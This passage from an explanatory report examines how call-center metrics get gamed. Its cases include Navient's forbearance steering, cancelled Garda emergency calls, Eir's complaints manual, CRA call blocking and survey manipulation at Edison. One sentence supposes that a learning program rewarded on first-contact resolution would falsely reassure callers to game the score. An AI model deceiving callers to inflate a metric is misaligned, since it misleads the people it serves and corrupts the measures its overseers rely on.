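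People who disliked losses more also tended to transfer less, but the effect persisted after the researchers controlled for this. Shortsightedness did not explain the data well either. They think a more complicated payment rule most likely led some players to fall back on a simple habit of avoiding transfers. Players who did worse on the comprehension questions transferred less under the penalty, and the gap shrank to two percentage points when the right choice was worth more. A learner that estimated the payoffs accurately would not make this mistake.

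A second experiment, with 121 participants, added a queue that was sometimes empty. Participants who transferred a request when no other was waiting had to sit idle, so transferring was worth less. With a 30-unit second attempt, participants transferred 65% of the time when another request was waiting and 40% when none was. This time they showed no systematic error in either direction.

The participants were online workers with no real callers, so the experiments are evidence about how people respond to a scoring rule, but they don't measure how common needless transfers are in call centers. Real workers may also refer more customers on busy days even when no points are at stake. *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2017) found that when midwives, who act as gatekeepers to physicians, had more patients each, they gave fewer epidurals in straightforward labors and referred more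 of the complicated ones to physicians. In a call center, a similar pattern would look like agents transferring hard calls to protect their averages, when they may just have too much to do.

Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, extend the gatekeeper framework beyond phone calls to other channels, including chatbots that must make the same decision to keep a request or hand it to someone else.

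### Dell's wrong queues

At the computer maker Dell, a routing problem could easily have been mistaken for gaming. *Dell Focuses on Customer Service* (Elfenbein, 2006) reposts part of a 2006 BusinessWeek interview with Richard Hunter, then the new head of Dell's customer service. Hunter said the company was transferring close to 45% of about half a million consumer calls a week, or about 225,000.

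Dell also rewarded agents in a way that would encourage them to pass callers on. In *Why Global Sites Matter*, a post on the company's blog, a manager wrote that Dell had measured and rewarded agents on call length instead of on whether they fully resolved the issue, but had switched its focus to first-contact resolution over the preceding couple of months. The manager said Dell would rather have a 30-minute call that fixes the problem than a 20-minute call that leads to another.

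Hunter attributed the transfers to Dell's narrow phone queues, such as one for hardware support on consumers' Dimension desktops and another for the same desktops in small businesses. A customer with a laptop could reach a desktop technician, who had to send the call elsewhere, possibly to another country. Another post on the blog supports him. In it, Dell explained that agents had to transfer callers because each could see only a small piece of the business. Someone who knew only about the transfers and the reward might instead conclude that agents were getting rid of callers to keep their calls short.

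Hunter was new in the job and risked little by blaming how his predecessors had organized the queues, but his explanation fits what Dell did next. According to Dell's *The Telephone System… Getting It Right*, the company simplified its phone menus and updated its speech software to recognize more of the words customers use for its products. More customers also entered a code that identified their computer. Within three months, transfers had fallen by about 15,000 a week.

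That is only about 7% of the 225,000 in Hunter's figures, if the two numbers cover the same calls. The changes so far had left most of the narrow queues in place, so the remaining transfers could still have come mainly from bad routing. Some agents may also have taken advantage of the confusion, since nobody would notice one more transfer among so many. Figures for individual agents would help settle the question, but neither Hunter nor the blog posts give them.

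If the phone menu sends laptop owners to desktop technicians, all the technicians in that queue should have similarly high transfer rates, because each gets about the same mix of callers. Large differences within one queue, like those at the bank, suggest that the cause lies with the agents, though it could be skill as easily as gaming. The timing of the transfers also helps identify the cause, because a technician who realizes that the caller owns a laptop will usually transfer him within a minute or so. If an agent's transfers cluster just before a time limit in the scorecard, the phone menu is a much less likely explanation.

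### Why pausing a loan was quicker than lowering the payment

A transferred caller may still get a solution from the next person, but a caller who accepts a poor answer has no reason to keep looking for a better one. The most detailed allegations about such answers concern Navient, once the largest US student loan servicer. Servicers collect borrowers' payments and advise them on their options.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued Navient in January 2017. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2017) centers on borrowers who called because they couldn't afford their payments. Navient could offer them two kinds of relief on a federal loan. Forbearance lets a borrower stop or reduce payments for a limited time while interest builds up. An income-driven repayment plan sets the monthly payment according to income and family size, and it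 can be zero. In most of these plans, the government pays the unpaid interest on subsidized loans for up to three years and forgives whatever remains after 20 to 25 years of qualifying payments. Forbearance suits someone who will be short of money for two months, but someone who will be poor for years usually does better with an income-driven plan.

When CFPB director Richard Cordray announced the suit, he said that an agent could arrange forbearance in a few minutes, often with no paperwork, while an income-driven plan required paperwork and longer discussions (*Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Richard Cordray on the Navient Enforcement Action*). Navient did not dispute that the plans took longer. Its lawyers pointed out in the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2019) that an agent could not enroll anyone in such a plan by phone, because the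 borrower had to submit a written application and proof of income.

The dispute is over whether agents avoided the longer conversation because of how Navient paid them. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint*, filed in a separate suit, alleges that Navient based agents' pay partly on average call time and gave them an incentive to push forbearance until at least the fall of 2014. A former employee who worked there in 2011 and 2012 recalled that agents had to keep their calls to about six minutes to get a bonus. The employee often took ten minutes, trying to find out whether borrowers qualified for lower payments. Supervisors complained about the long calls, and the employee never got a bonus, though colleagues who kept calls short or hung up on customers did.

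A hypothetical day shows how such a limit would work if it applied to the average call length. An agent takes 40 calls, ten of them from borrowers who need an income-driven plan. A proper conversation about the plans takes 12 minutes. Arranging forbearance instead takes five, as does each of the other 30 calls. If *k* of the ten borrowers get the full conversation, her average is 5 + 7*k*/40 minutes.

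*average = (40 × 5 + 7k) ÷ 40 minutes*

She gets her bonus if *k* is five, which makes the average 5.9 minutes, but not if *k* is six, which makes it 6.05. So she can give five borrowers the right advice and still get the bonus if she gives the other five forbearance. An agent who wanted to be helpful but needed the money might well choose this compromise.

The quick answer would also score well on most of the other metrics. It involves no transfer, and the borrower is probably relieved that the payments have stopped, so a survey that day might well be favorable. By Illinois's figures, borrowers with three or more forbearances in a row averaged six months in each, so many would have no reason to call again within even a thirty-day repeat-call window, and the call would count as resolved. A reviewer who checked the advice could mark it down, but on a scorecard like the Canadian one, where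 handle time counts for far more than accuracy, the agent might still get a better overall score.

### What it cost the borrowers

Suppose a borrower owes $30,000 at 6% interest and spends two years in forbearance without paying anything. The servicer then adds the $3,600 of unpaid interest to the debt, and the borrower pays interest on that too, or $216 in the first year. Under an income-driven plan, the government would have covered the $3,600 if the loans were all subsidized and the borrower qualified for a zero payment. On unsubsidized loans, the interest would still have built up, but the borrower could have been making progress toward forgiveness.

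Illinois alleges that between January 2010 and March 2015, Navient put more than 1.5 million borrowers into two or more consecutive forbearances totaling at least a year. By the end, it had added nearly $4 billion in unpaid interest to their loans, or roughly $2,700 per borrower. This is best read as an upper limit on the cost of bad advice in that group, because some borrowers would not have qualified for a better plan or would have turned it down, and some would have built up interest either way.

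Navient's chief executive, Jack Remondi, made a similar objection in a letter to the Education Department. Two senators had described the $4 billion as unnecessary interest, and Remondi (2019) called the figure bogus because interest accrues on most loans under any repayment plan. An attached fact sheet says that even the CFPB never made this claim. But Cordray came close in 2017, when he spoke of up to $4 billion in "extra interest charges" on loans repeatedly in forbearance.

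Another figure in the Illinois Attorney General's complaint is more telling because it covers borrowers who did qualify for help. Nearly 26% of borrowers who enrolled in an income-driven plan with a payment of zero had been in voluntary forbearance at some point in the preceding twelve months. Most of them had entered forbearance more than three months before they enrolled, so it probably wasn't just to cover the time Navient took to process their applications. Many could presumably have had the zero payment sooner.

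### Navient's defense

Navient argued that borrowers often use forbearance and income-driven plans together. Under federal rules, a borrower who has fallen behind can't enter a plan until something covers the missed payments, and forbearance does that. It also gives the borrower time to collect tax returns or pay stubs. So a call that ends in forbearance may be the first step toward a better plan.

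Navient also disputed the individual cases. The CFPB had alleged harm to hundreds of thousands of people, but by early 2019 it was relying on 15 named borrowers. Navient's lawyers had questioned 14 of them under oath, and according to the brief, all 14 had received information about income-driven plans, and agents had discussed the plans by phone with all but one. One borrower took a forbearance in August 2016, after Navient had emailed him about the plans at least eight times, and enrolled in one that December. Delays like his could account for some of the borrowers in the Illinois figure.

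This is a weakness in the CFPB's case, though the emails aren't relevant to call times. A bonus for short calls would affect what agents said on the phone, and Navient could send any number of letters without making calls longer. Fourteen people are also too few to show what agents usually did.

Former employees said that Navient required calls to average about seven minutes. Remondi's fact sheet responds that the company's policies do not set limits on call times. That doesn't answer the allegation about pay, since a company can allow calls of any length and still give a bonus for a low average. The fact sheet also cites a supervisor who testified that supervisors listened to calls that ran over 10 to 15 minutes and to very short ones. Listening to the very short calls might catch an agent who hung up on people, but it would probably miss one who took five minutes to arrange a forbearance.

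Navient's best argument is that forbearance reduced its own income. Under its federal contract, the government paid it $2.85 a month for a borrower who was up to date and $1.05 for one in forbearance. If ten more minutes of an agent's time cost $5, the extra $1.80 a month would pay for them within three months. The argument covers only part of the business, because just over half of Navient's 12 million customers had accounts under that contract. It is also weak evidence about how agents behaved, because an agent with a bonus for short calls gains from a needless forbearance even if the company loses money.

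Any agents who steered borrowers for the bonus were gaming the metric at Navient's expense if Remondi was right about the company's interests, but were closer to doing what management wanted if the CFPB was right. The CFPB's later director, Rohit Chopra, took the second view, saying in *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on the Navient Enforcement Action* that the company encouraged its employees to push forbearance to keep costs down.

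Navient's internal documents give mixed evidence on whether it pushed agents to offer forbearance. A 2010 memo to executives included the line "Our battle cry remains forbear them." Remondi replied that the next sentence limited this to borrowers who could neither pay nor use other programs. Navient's training materials told agents, in red type, to consider forbearance only after exhausting all other options. Agents who had read that and still offered forbearance first were breaking a written rule, even if their managers may have wanted them to.

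### What the recorded calls show

Illinois reviewed a sample of 200 calls and found that in over half of them, agents offered forbearance or deferment, another kind of pause, without mentioning any other option. When it plotted the calls by length, the number in which agents offered only a pause rose up to about six minutes, and agents mentioned income-driven plans more often in longer calls. Illinois treats this as support for the former employee's account of the bonus. But the plans take a long time to explain, so one would expect the same pattern even without a bonus.

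The Education Department came to the opposite conclusion about Navient. Its Federal Student Aid office visited the company in March 2017 and reviewed 2,388 calls, according to *FSA Review of Navient*. In 220 of them, about 9%, the agent offered only forbearance. After Navient sent details of each case, the department concluded that the company was not improperly steering borrowers. Navient's use of forbearance was in line with that of other servicers, its forbearances were among the shortest, and its borrowers were among the most likely to be in income-driven plans. Its calls were also longer than average, whereas pushing people into forbearance should have made them shorter.

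The comparison with other servicers is good evidence that Navient was not unusually bad by 2017, when the reviewed calls took place. It is weaker evidence about the period that matters most here, when agents had the pay incentive, which Illinois says lasted until at least the fall of 2014. The two samples are too different to show that ending the incentive caused the drop from over 50% to 9%, though such a drop would be expected if Navient had ended it before 2017. Illinois counted deferments as well as forbearances, and neither source gives the number of callers who needed a repayment plan. A better test would compare what the same agents told similar borrowers before and after a change in the bonus.

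The case ended without a trial on September 12, 2024, when the court entered a stipulated judgment, which both sides had agreed on. According to the CFPB's *Navient Corporation, Navient Solutions, Inc. and Pioneer Credit Recovery, Inc.*, the order required $100 million in compensation for borrowers and a $20 million penalty, and it permanently banned Navient from servicing loans that the government makes directly to students. The $120 million can't be attributed to steering alone, because the suit also covered misapplied payments, misleading renewal notices and false credit reports about disabled borrowers. In its press release, the CFPB said that Navient had steered borrowers, but the court never ruled on whether agents did this or whether they did it for the bonus.

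## Closing cases early and discouraging repeat calls

First-contact resolution measures how often a problem is solved on the first contact, so someone has to decide whether it was solved. A center can let the agent decide, ask the caller, or wait to see whether the caller calls back. An agent can improve the score under any of these methods without solving the problem. For example, when a borrower accepts a pause on his loan that he doesn't need, his case counts as solved until he calls again.

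### Who decides that a problem is solved

Suppose an agent takes 100 calls and solves 70 of the callers' problems. Her true resolution rate is 70%.

An agent who enters the closing code herself can mark every call as resolved and get a 100% resolution rate. A center can check her by counting how often her cases reopen. But if she opens a new case when a caller returns, instead of reopening the old one, each case shows only one contact, and an unsolved problem that led to two calls counts as two resolved cases.

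Asking callers is a better check because they gain nothing from her score. But when the survey comes at the end of the call, the man with the late refund knows only what the agent has told him. If ten of the 30 callers with unsolved problems realize they are unsolved and the other 20 believe her, 90 of the 100 will say that she solved their problem. She can raise that number by sounding more certain than she is.

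The repeat-call method doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, but the agent can influence when people call.

### Telling callers to wait ten days

Suppose the repeat-call window is seven days. Of the 30 callers with unsolved problems, 24 call back within the window and six give up, and none of the other callers call back.

*measured resolution = (100 − 24) ÷ 100 = 76%*

The score is already six points too high because of the callers who gave up. Now suppose the agent says the correction will take ten days to show up, and 18 of the 24 wait that long before calling again.

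*measured resolution = (100 − 6) ÷ 100 = 94%*

She has still solved 70 problems, and 18 people have lost ten days. A learning program rewarded on this figure would have the same incentive to falsely reassure callers.

A 14-day window would bring the score back to 76%, but she could get around it by telling callers to wait three weeks. A long window also counts unrelated calls. If ten of the 70 satisfied callers phone about something else within 30 days, a 30-day window gives her 66%, which is less than she deserves.

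This is hard to police because "wait ten days" is often good advice. If the refund office needs nine days, it prevents a pointless call. A reviewer would have to compare the wait an agent tells callers to expect with how long the work takes. The center could also plot callbacks by day. A jump on the eighth day among one agent's callers would be suspicious, while a jump among everyone's callers more likely comes from the script. Like waiting out a short-call limit, though, this trick is inferred from the formula. Nobody was caught using it in the audits and court cases here, which involve cruder methods.

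### Cancelled emergency calls in Ireland

Ireland's national police, the Garda Síochána, log calls for help in a computer-aided dispatch system. A call taker enters the details, and a dispatcher sends officers and later closes the incident with a code. Closing an incident normally creates a record in Pulse, the police database that supervisors use to make sure somebody follows up, but an incident closed as cancelled never gets a record there.

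Garda Síochána's *CAD Incident Review Briefing* (2021) reports that staff closed as cancelled 202,931 (14%) of the 1,445,161 incidents between January 2019 and October 2020. Of the cancelled incidents, 3,120 concerned domestic or sexual violence. The force discovered the problem in October 2020, when a chief superintendent looked into why some incidents weren't reaching Pulse. The Policing Authority, which oversees the force, later hired Derek Penman, a former chief inspector of constabulary in Scotland, to examine how the police had responded.

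*Interim Update on the Preliminary Examination of the Garda Síochána CAD Review* (Penman, 2021) considers it unlikely that users cancelled incidents by accident. The dispatch system dates from 1987 and runs on typed commands, so users have to choose deliberately what to enter. The review therefore did not accept that the aging system was to blame, as the police commissioner, Drew Harris, had appeared to claim, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Shifting position' on why 999 calls were cancelled 'perplexing'*.

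People sometimes cancel incidents deliberately for innocent reasons, such as removing duplicates. But the training materials allowed cancellation only in limited situations, and never for domestic or sexual violence, and Penman found nothing wrong with the training. He did find cases in which officers had gone to the scene, helped the victim and then asked the dispatcher to cancel the incident. Cancelling spared the officers the follow-up work, and some dispatchers agreed to it without asking why.

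None of this was well hidden. The system records the number of whoever cancels an incident, as trainees learned. According to the police briefing, at least two staff were assigned to 78% of the incidents closed early, and to 89% of those involving domestic or sexual violence. People who cancelled incidents under their own number, with a colleague involved, probably either thought it was acceptable or didn't expect anyone to check.

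Sergeants were supposed to review every incident on their shift, but the police told Penman that they lacked the capacity, and they kept no record of which incidents they had reviewed. He concluded that supervision and quality checks were either not followed or not effective. The workload partly explains this. The control rooms and stations logged about 2,150 incidents a day, which would take about 36 hours to review at one minute each. Reviewing only the cancellations, about 300 a day, would have taken five hours for the whole country, but the old system had very limited reporting, and the review team later had to retrieve the cancelled incidents one at a time.

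In November 2020 the police changed the software so that only supervisors could cancel incidents. Some call takers kept cancelling them by typing an "X" in another field until a second change in December stopped this. The "X" had been a legitimate method in training, so Penman accepted that some staff may not have heard about the new rule. The force also abolished a code for information calls that staff had misused, but one of its replacements, for "intelligence received," did not send incidents to Pulse either. By October 2021 staff had used it on 19,709 incidents, though the police believed that relatively few of these were improper closures.

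### How many of the cancellations were invalid

RTÉ's *Review finds 'substantial shortcomings' in garda handling of 999 calls* overcounts when it describes all of the more than 200,000 calls as improperly cancelled. The Journal reported that the police review had found that many were valid cancellations or duplicate calls. But the police counted invalid cancellations only in the groups of calls they thought most dangerous, and the count changed as the review went on.

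| Date in 2021 | Closed incidents covered | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| June | 3,120, domestic or sexual violence | 65% (assumed) |
| July | 5,871, also missing persons and health | 2,860 (49%) |
| October | Just over 5,800, same types | 2,689 (about 46%) |

The July figures come from Garda Síochána's *CAD (Computer Aided Dispatch) Review* (2021) and the October ones from The Irish Times' *Garda watchdog ‘not remotely reassured’ by response to cancelled 999 calls*. By October the police had found that 114 of the invalid closures involved crimes.

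The 46% can't be applied to all 202,931 cancellations, because the reviewed incidents make up less than 3% of that total and the police judged them by a stricter rule. Cancelling is valid if someone reports a minor collision and calls back to say that help is no longer needed, but not if they reported domestic violence, because officers must attend anyway.

A case in Penman's (2022) *Final Report on the Examination of the Garda Síochána review* supports the stricter rule. A caller reported domestic abuse, then called again to cancel, and no officers went. Four hours later the caller phoned to report an assault. Penman could not tell whether an earlier visit would have prevented it, but the case shows that a frightened caller's word that a problem is over may be unreliable.

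After the software change, the share of incidents closed as cancelled fell from 14% to 6%. If 6% is the proper rate, the other eight points come to about 116,000 unwarranted cancellations in total over the 22 months. This rough estimate could be well off in either direction, because some of the remaining 6% were probably improper too, and some staff may have stopped making valid cancellations because they now needed a supervisor.

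A better figure is unlikely to become available, because Penman recommended that the police stop reviewing old incidents. Penman's reasons were that further checks would be expensive and were unlikely to uncover harm or help victims.

The two sides also disagreed about what an invalid closure meant for the caller. Senior officers said that nobody had come to physical harm and that the failure was mostly in record-keeping. The Policing Authority's chairman, Bob Collins, had listened to some of the calls and said he was "not remotely reassured." Penman's team listened to 210 recordings and identified no direct harm, but could not rule it out where nobody could identify the caller. Many victims the police contacted during the review were surprised to hear from them and had no complaint, probably because officers had come at the time. So an invalid closure could mean anything from missing paperwork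 to a call for help to which no officer came.

### Why the incidents were cancelled

None of these sources links the cancellations to a target. The best-supported explanation is that some officers wanted to avoid work. Harris told the Policing Authority that the force put great emphasis on callbacks to victims of domestic abuse, and that an officer could avoid them by keeping the incident off Pulse. BreakingNews.ie's *Garda cooperation over 999 calls profoundly disappointing* (2021) adds that Harris did not contradict media reports of officers coordinating cancellations over WhatsApp to avoid paperwork, though he thought the truth was not quite as reported.

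The performance measure Penman mentions for the control rooms is how fast they answer emergency calls, and cancelling an incident after answering does not directly improve that speed. Leaving incidents off Pulse would have raised officers' scores if the force had measured them by the share of Pulse incidents with a completed callback, but nobody has said the force used such a measure.

Penman also found that the police at first made little effort to ask staff why they cancelled. The force acknowledged that possible disciplinary action had inhibited those conversations. A few individuals made a disproportionate number of the incorrect cancellations, which suggests personal habits more than a pressure that everyone felt equally. On this evidence, the Irish case documents early closure well but does not show that staff were gaming a metric.

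### Eir's complaints manual

In January 2021, the Irish telecom company Eir stopped letting customers log formal complaints through its main customer-care number. They had to call a special complaints line or fill in an online form instead. Eir's training manual then told agents never to give any customer the complaints number or the web address, according to The Irish Times' *Eircom customer service manuals warned staff not to obey law, court told* (2024).

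Customers could get through by saying "I want to log a formal complaint" or asking for a reference number for ComReg, the telecom regulator, but not by saying "I want to complain" or asking for a supervisor. The company therefore treated customers who knew the rules as having a complaint, while others with the same problem often waited a long time for an answer.

Agents who gave out the number faced discipline for "call avoidance," a term that normally covers agents who dodge callers. They therefore risked punishment for telling customers how to use a procedure that the law required. The rule may have been meant to stop agents from getting rid of angry customers by sending them to the complaints line, much as others transfer callers needlessly, but it could have done that without forbidding every referral.

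RTÉ's *Eir had deliberate policy to prevent customer complaints, court hears* describes a woman whose mobile phone kept dropping calls. Over six months she phoned the company 13 times, sent five emails and contacted it eight times on social media. When she asked for a complaint number, the company told her she didn't need one. If her calls were evenly spaced, they came about 15 days apart. A measure that treats a call as resolved when the customer doesn't call back within seven days would then count all 13 as resolved, while one with a thirty-day window would count only the last.

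The case came to court in April 2024. ComReg's *District Court Prosecution Update from 15 April 2024* (2024) lists 12 guilty pleas and 10 convictions for failures such as not sending customers an acknowledgment with a reference number within two working days. The fines totaled €7,500. The company had offered to give €20,000 to charity instead, but the judge refused because of what he had read in the manual.

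Eir disputed what the manual meant. According to The Journal, the company said ComReg had misread the documents and taken training slides out of context, though it is hard to think of a context in which "under no circumstances" would mean something milder. In The Irish Times' *Serious unprecedented and incorrect allegations* (2024), Eir denies ever telling staff to break the rules, and ComReg replies that Eir had supplied the manual itself and had not disputed the facts of the ten cases. The guilty pleas cover the mishandled complaints and do not establish why somebody wrote the manual that way.

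The agents who followed the manual were not gaming anything. The company may have been gaming its complaint count, since refusing to log complaints lowers it, but there is no evidence that it had a target for that count. Its lawyer told the court that complaints had been falling since the period in question, but a drop in logged complaints would be poor evidence of better service because the company had recently made complaints so hard to log.

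### Friction without an order

Few companies put such instructions in writing. *That Dropped Call With Customer Service* (Colin, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, describes "sludge," needless friction that keeps people from getting what they are owed. Colin became interested after his car lost power on the road and he spent months calling Ford, where he was repeatedly cut off or transferred to the wrong person.

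Colin discussed the article on *Your Call Is Important to Us*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible. He said he thinks executives ask for certain numbers, not for bad service, and the pressure passes down to agents, who are penalized for escalating too many calls or giving too many credits. An agent may then discourage callers without knowing what her superiors intended.

That is plausible, and it would explain why manuals like Eir's are rarely found. But Colin's evidence is mostly testimony, above all from Amas Tenumah, who worked his way up from call-center agent to manager. Tenumah laughed at the idea that the dropped calls were accidents. His experience inside many call centers gives his view weight, but he doesn't say how many dropped calls are deliberate. Recordings like those at the US tax agency seldom show whether a call was dropped on purpose, and Colin concedes that intent is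 hard to prove.

### Calls that never reach an agent

The Canada Revenue Agency is the clearest case of a target leading managers to turn callers away. Agents there don't control which calls get through. Some calls are blocked, and the caller hears a busy signal or a message to try later or visit the website. Others are deflected to the automated service, without the option of speaking to an agent.

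The Canada Revenue Agency blocked about 29 million of 53.5 million calls between March 2016 and March 2017, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report 2—Call Centres—Canada Revenue Agency*. The agency still aimed to answer 80% of calls within two minutes at the time, and blocking calls made that target easier to meet. Suppose 100 people call in an hour and the agents can serve 40. If all 100 join a queue, perhaps ten of those served will have waited less than two minutes, so the score is 25% of answered calls. If the center lets a caller in only when an agent is about to be free, the agents still serve 40 people, but the score is 100%.

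The two-minute limit influenced the agency's decision to block calls. Global News' *CRA call centre only picks up the phone one third* cites the auditor general's explanation that blocking a call made the limit easier to meet than letting the person wait. This fits the definition of metric gaming, though managers did it instead of agents. The agency also had other reasons to block calls. It had more than it could handle, and a busy signal wastes less of a person's time than an hour on hold that leads nowhere.

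The agency also reported that about 90% of callers reached an agent or the self-service system. The auditor general told a parliamentary hearing, in testimony published by the House of Commons of Canada, that this figure excluded blocked calls. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2017) calculated that only 36% of calls were answered, including those that spent at least a minute in the automated system. These answered calls numbered about 19 million, or 79% of the calls that the agency did not block. Blocked callers kept trying, and callers made an average of three or four attempts a week.

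Blocking has since almost disappeared, with 48,000 calls blocked in 2024–25, and deflection has replaced it. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada counted about 8.6 million deflected calls that year, more than a quarter of all calls received, and over 4 million in April 2025 alone. The Canada Revenue Agency deflects calls once the average wait passes 30 minutes, according to 华侨网's *太离谱！CRA竟给纳税人提供错误信息，逾三分之一来电无人接* (2026), a report from a Chinese-language Canadian news site.

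Deflection looks less like gaming than the old blocking did, because the auditors list it among the reasons the agency missed its target. In 2024–25 the agency answered only 18% of calls within 15 minutes, against a goal of 65%. It more likely deflected calls because it was running short of agents, whose number fell from 5,837 to 4,547 in a year. Callers are no happier, and complaints about the agency rose 27% in 2025–26 (Niari, 2026, *Ombudsperson flags rising frustration with CRA services in new report*), though these also cover matters such as delayed processing.

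Turning callers away can also inflate first-contact resolution if a center counts only the repeat calls that agents answer. In the earlier example, 24 callers try again within seven days. About a third of calls to the Canadian agency reached an agent in 2024–25. At that rate, if each of the 24 tried once, eight would get through, and measured resolution would rise from 76% to 92%. A center could avoid this error by counting every attempt to call back, including those it blocks or deflects.

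## Coaching customers and choosing who is surveyed

Callers who never reach an agent are also missing from the satisfaction score, which counts only people who answer a survey after the call. An agent can influence their answers by asking for a top rating, and she can add that anything less will cost her a bonus or get her into trouble. She can also change who answers by keeping unhappy callers from getting the survey.

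### What twenty missing surveys do

Suppose 70 of an agent's 100 callers are satisfied. If all 100 receive the survey and answer honestly, she scores 70%. Now suppose 20 of the 30 dissatisfied callers never receive it.

*satisfaction score = 70 ÷ (100 − 20) = 87.5%*

To do as well by persuasion, she would have to get 17 or 18 of the 30 to answer favorably. That is probably much harder with people who have just heard that they won't get a refund.

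She can also influence who answers without blocking anyone. Suppose every caller gets the survey and 20% normally reply, but she encourages the callers who sound happy, which doubles their reply rate. Then 28 of 70 satisfied callers and six of 30 dissatisfied ones reply, and she scores 82%. A car-service advisor told the consultant Toister that he promotes the survey only when a customer seems pleased, since a run of poor ratings could get him fired.

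### Does asking for a top score work?

The experiments give little reason to think so, though none tested an agent who told real callers that her job was at stake.

In *The Effect of Requests for Positive Evaluations on Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, Jones, Taylor and Reynolds (2014) tested whether asking customers for a positive evaluation backfires, as it might if people resist pressure. Participants imagined dealing with a salesperson who either did or didn't make this request. According to Dawn (2014), those who imagined the request rated their satisfaction at 6.82 on average on a nine-point scale, against 7.23 for the others. The request also made participants less willing to buy again or recommend the business, but only if they tended to see events as under their own control.

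The difference of 0.41 points is about 5% of the scale's range. Participants only imagined the sales encounters, so no real salesperson stood to lose a bonus, and the experiment leaves out much of the sympathy that a plea relies on.

Telling customers about a survey in advance may also lower scores. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Asking for Trouble* describes research on about 100 customers of a software-service center. Those who knew beforehand that they would be asked for feedback gave an average rating of 3.7 out of 5, and the others gave 4.2. Expecting to judge the service may have made people look for faults. An agent who mentions the survey at the end of a call would avoid some of this effect, since the caller has already formed an impression.

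The case closest to call-center work is that of Southern California Edison, a power company. From 1997 to 2003, its regulator offered it rewards for customer satisfaction, measured as the share of surveyed customers who gave a 5 or a "5+" on a scale from 1 to 5+. Each percentage point within the reward range was worth $2 million a year, up to $10 million, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR)* (2008). The score averaged results from four parts of the company, including its phone centers.

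Agents who asked for a 5+ were following instructions from Edison, which promoted the 5+ heavily. Staff gave out pens, coffee cups and golf balls with the 5+ slogan, and one employee had to answer the phone with "Five-plus is a must." Phone-center agents learned from a document about a "5+" script competition that the company would monitor them.

After the regulator began investigating, an expert hired by Edison tested two scripts by phone in 2006. Some customers heard that they might get a survey and that Edison wanted to provide 5+ service. Others also heard that any score below five would count as a failure. A control group heard nothing about a survey. Neither script raised scores by a statistically significant amount, and most people who heard one didn't remember it.

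The California Public Utilities Commission rejected the test because it didn't resemble what had happened at Edison. The case centered on planners, who designed electrical connections for customers. They often met customers in person, asked for a high score several times during a project, and sometimes said they would get in trouble without one. In the test, customers heard a single request from a stranger on the phone, often during a call about something minor like turning on service.

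These are good reasons to doubt that the test applies to planners, but they make it more relevant to call centers, where a single request from a stranger is normal. Still, Edison had money at stake, and a statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a small effect. A test with 1,000 people in each group would usually miss a rise of two percentage points, and a rise of that size in all four parts of the company could have been worth $4 million a year to Edison.

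Evidence from car dealers doesn't show a benefit either. F&I and Showroom's *Dealers Lose When Influencing Satisfaction Surveys* (2004) reports on a J.D. Power study of 97,000 buyers' experiences with dealers' service departments. The 6% who said a dealer had tried to influence their answers gave an average score of 795 out of 1,000, 72 points lower than the rest. But dealers were twice as likely to try this when the service had gone badly, so the bad service may explain much of the gap.

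Newer field research mostly measures outcomes other than the score, such as spending and tips. *Mere Measurement Plus* describes a field experiment at a retail chain in which customers whose survey began by asking what had gone well spent 8.25% more over the next year than customers whose survey lacked that question. The American Marketing Association's *Want to increase sales?* (2017) gives the averages as $143.16 and $132.25, from a study with more than 27,000 customers. But asking what went well is different from asking for a ten, and higher spending doesn't show whether ratings rose. Studies of ride apps and a restaurant, summarized by the University of Minnesota, found that customers tipped about 17% less when asked to rate the service first. That finding doesn't show the effect of asking for a high rating either.

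### When a low score hurts the agent

Pleading might work better than a simple request because the caller doesn't want to harm anyone. The best evidence for this comes from an online labor market where employers could rate a worker publicly and also give private feedback that the worker would never see. According to the education site tutor2u, almost 30% of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again still gave at least four stars out of five in public. Some may have felt sorry for the worker, while others may have feared a bad rating in return. Callers don't have to fear a bad rating, so the effect could be smaller in a call center.

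The direct evidence from call centers is thin. The Los Angeles Times article *Customer surveys have taken over the world* (2020) quotes Adriana Bourgeois, who took billing calls for AT&T at the outsourcing company Teleperformance in Louisiana. She said callers were upset with the company but could express it only by rating the employee poorly. Agents learned tricks to protect their scores, such as presenting a routine rebate that every caller got as a special favor. This deceives the caller without mentioning the survey. The account comes from one former employee, and Teleperformance didn't respond to the newspaper.

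There are better figures on how often car dealers plead. The car-information site TrueDelta asked new-car buyers what the salesperson or manager had said about the survey, and got 1,728 responses. Ensing's *Let me help you with that* gives the results, which overlap because some buyers reported more than one tactic.

| What the dealer said or did | Share of buyers |
|---|---|
| Asked to fix any problems before the buyer reported them | 36% |
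| Asked for perfect scores without begging | 28% |
| Said that a bonus depended on perfect scores | 9% |
| Begged for perfect scores | 8% |
| Offered a gift for cooperating with one of the requests | 2% |

About 23% of the people TrueDelta asked took part, and those with an experience to report may have been more likely to respond. The figures also can't be applied to call centers, because a car salesperson spends hours with one buyer and may earn a large bonus from a few surveys, while a phone agent talks to dozens of people a day.

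### Wrong numbers at Edison

Edison's planners had an easier way to keep unhappy customers from being surveyed. They entered the phone numbers that Maritz Research, the independent firm running the survey, would call. Some planners swapped digits. Some entered toll-free numbers, which Maritz's software rejected, and others gave their own number or a relative's. They could also list the friendliest person on a project as the contact, even if that was the person who dug the ditch.

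A supervisor recalled a manager telling planners, "If that customer doesn't like us, he won't be getting a phone call." Edison said nobody had corroborated such accusations. But a former vice president told the company's lawyers he was sure every planner had at some point "slipped a digit" with a customer who would hurt the planner's score.

Meter readers could influence who was surveyed without falsifying anything. They pressed a button on a handheld device after a memorable conversation with a customer, and only those customers could enter the survey pool. A reader who had just had an argument could choose not to press it. Edison offered to refund the $2.4 million in rewards tied to meter reading because it had no practical way to check.

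Edison argued that the planners' falsifications had almost no effect. Maritz completed surveys for only about 1.6% of the orders it received, so a planner would have had to alter about 62 records to affect one survey on average. Those figures are correct, but they don't show that the effect on the score was small. If planners remove 20 of every 30 dissatisfied customers from the pool, a random sample of the remaining customers will still average 87.5%, however small the sample is.

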